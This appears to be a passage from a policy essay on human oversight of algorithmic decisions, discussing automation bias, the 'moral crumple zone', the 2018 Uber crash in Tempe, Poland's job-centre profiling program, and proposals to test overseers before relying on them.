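Letting either reviewer override the AI makes sense when a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction. The AI Act's rule on remote identification lets either person reject a match, which seems right where a false match could lead to an arrest. When the two harms are closer in size, requiring both reviewers to agree may be better. A second reviewer adds less if they see the first one's answer and tend to go along with it.

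EDPS's recommendations are sensible, but it supports many of them with cases in which something went wrong, which show what was missing but not how much it would have helped. EDPS also overstates the result of the 2008 Berlin experiment, which it cites for the claim that exposure to failures in training can reduce automation bias. The practice in that experiment did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

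### The nearest person takes the blame

When oversight fails, people often blame the overseer, even if the organisation made the job impossible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had limited control over it.

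In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she was too distracted to act in time and that Uber had not done enough to ensure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish's idea does not excuse the driver, who had chosen to watch the show, but it explains why an investigation should not stop with her. Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly, without an adequate safeguard against a predictable lapse. The EDPS recommends that investigators look for such causes, for example by asking why a controller faced too many alerts before asking why they missed one.

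Unfair blame can also make oversight worse. The Polish clerks had reason to expect trouble if they overrode the program, so accepting its result was safer for them. An organisation that blames overseers for its own design choices learns less from failures, because staff have more reason to hide them.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

Legal requirements for human oversight may do harm, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and found that people seem unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight then makes it easier for governments to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms. The Polish program fits this argument well. Officials could describe it as advisory because clerks had the final say, although clerks left its result unchanged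 in about 99 of every 100 cases.

Green would require a government agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Johann Laux made a related proposal in 2023, which EDPS summarises. He wants institutions to assume that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Institutions would therefore justify each system in a report, publish the results of tests on their overseers, rotate the people in supervisory roles and involve more than one person in decisions. Affected people could challenge the arrangement in court.

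Better interfaces and training have helped people catch errors in several experiments, so Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee AI well. But this does not weaken the case for his remedy, because the results vary so much between tasks, people and systems that no organisation can safely assume its own oversight works.

In Poland, the ministry would have had to test clerks on cases that included known errors, under their normal workload and usual managers, and show that the clerks corrected enough of the errors. This would have been harder than testing radiologists, because no later diagnosis can confirm which profile was correct for a person. The ministry would first have had to define a correct profile, and the job centres could have disputed that definition before the program affected anyone.

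Such a rule would be expensive for small organisations, because reliable tests need hundreds of cases. Several hospitals could share a collection of test scans, but each would still have to check that its own staff had enough time and authority. The rule could also delay a system that makes fewer errors than people do even without review. The institution could then justify the system by its accuracy without review and admit that it does not expect anyone to catch the remaining errors. People affected by those errors would then need a good way to appeal.

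Even a good test result would not justify every system. EDPS argues that systems which violate fundamental rights should be banned, because a reviewer cannot correct a use that is wrong in itself. For example, it says organisations should reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright.
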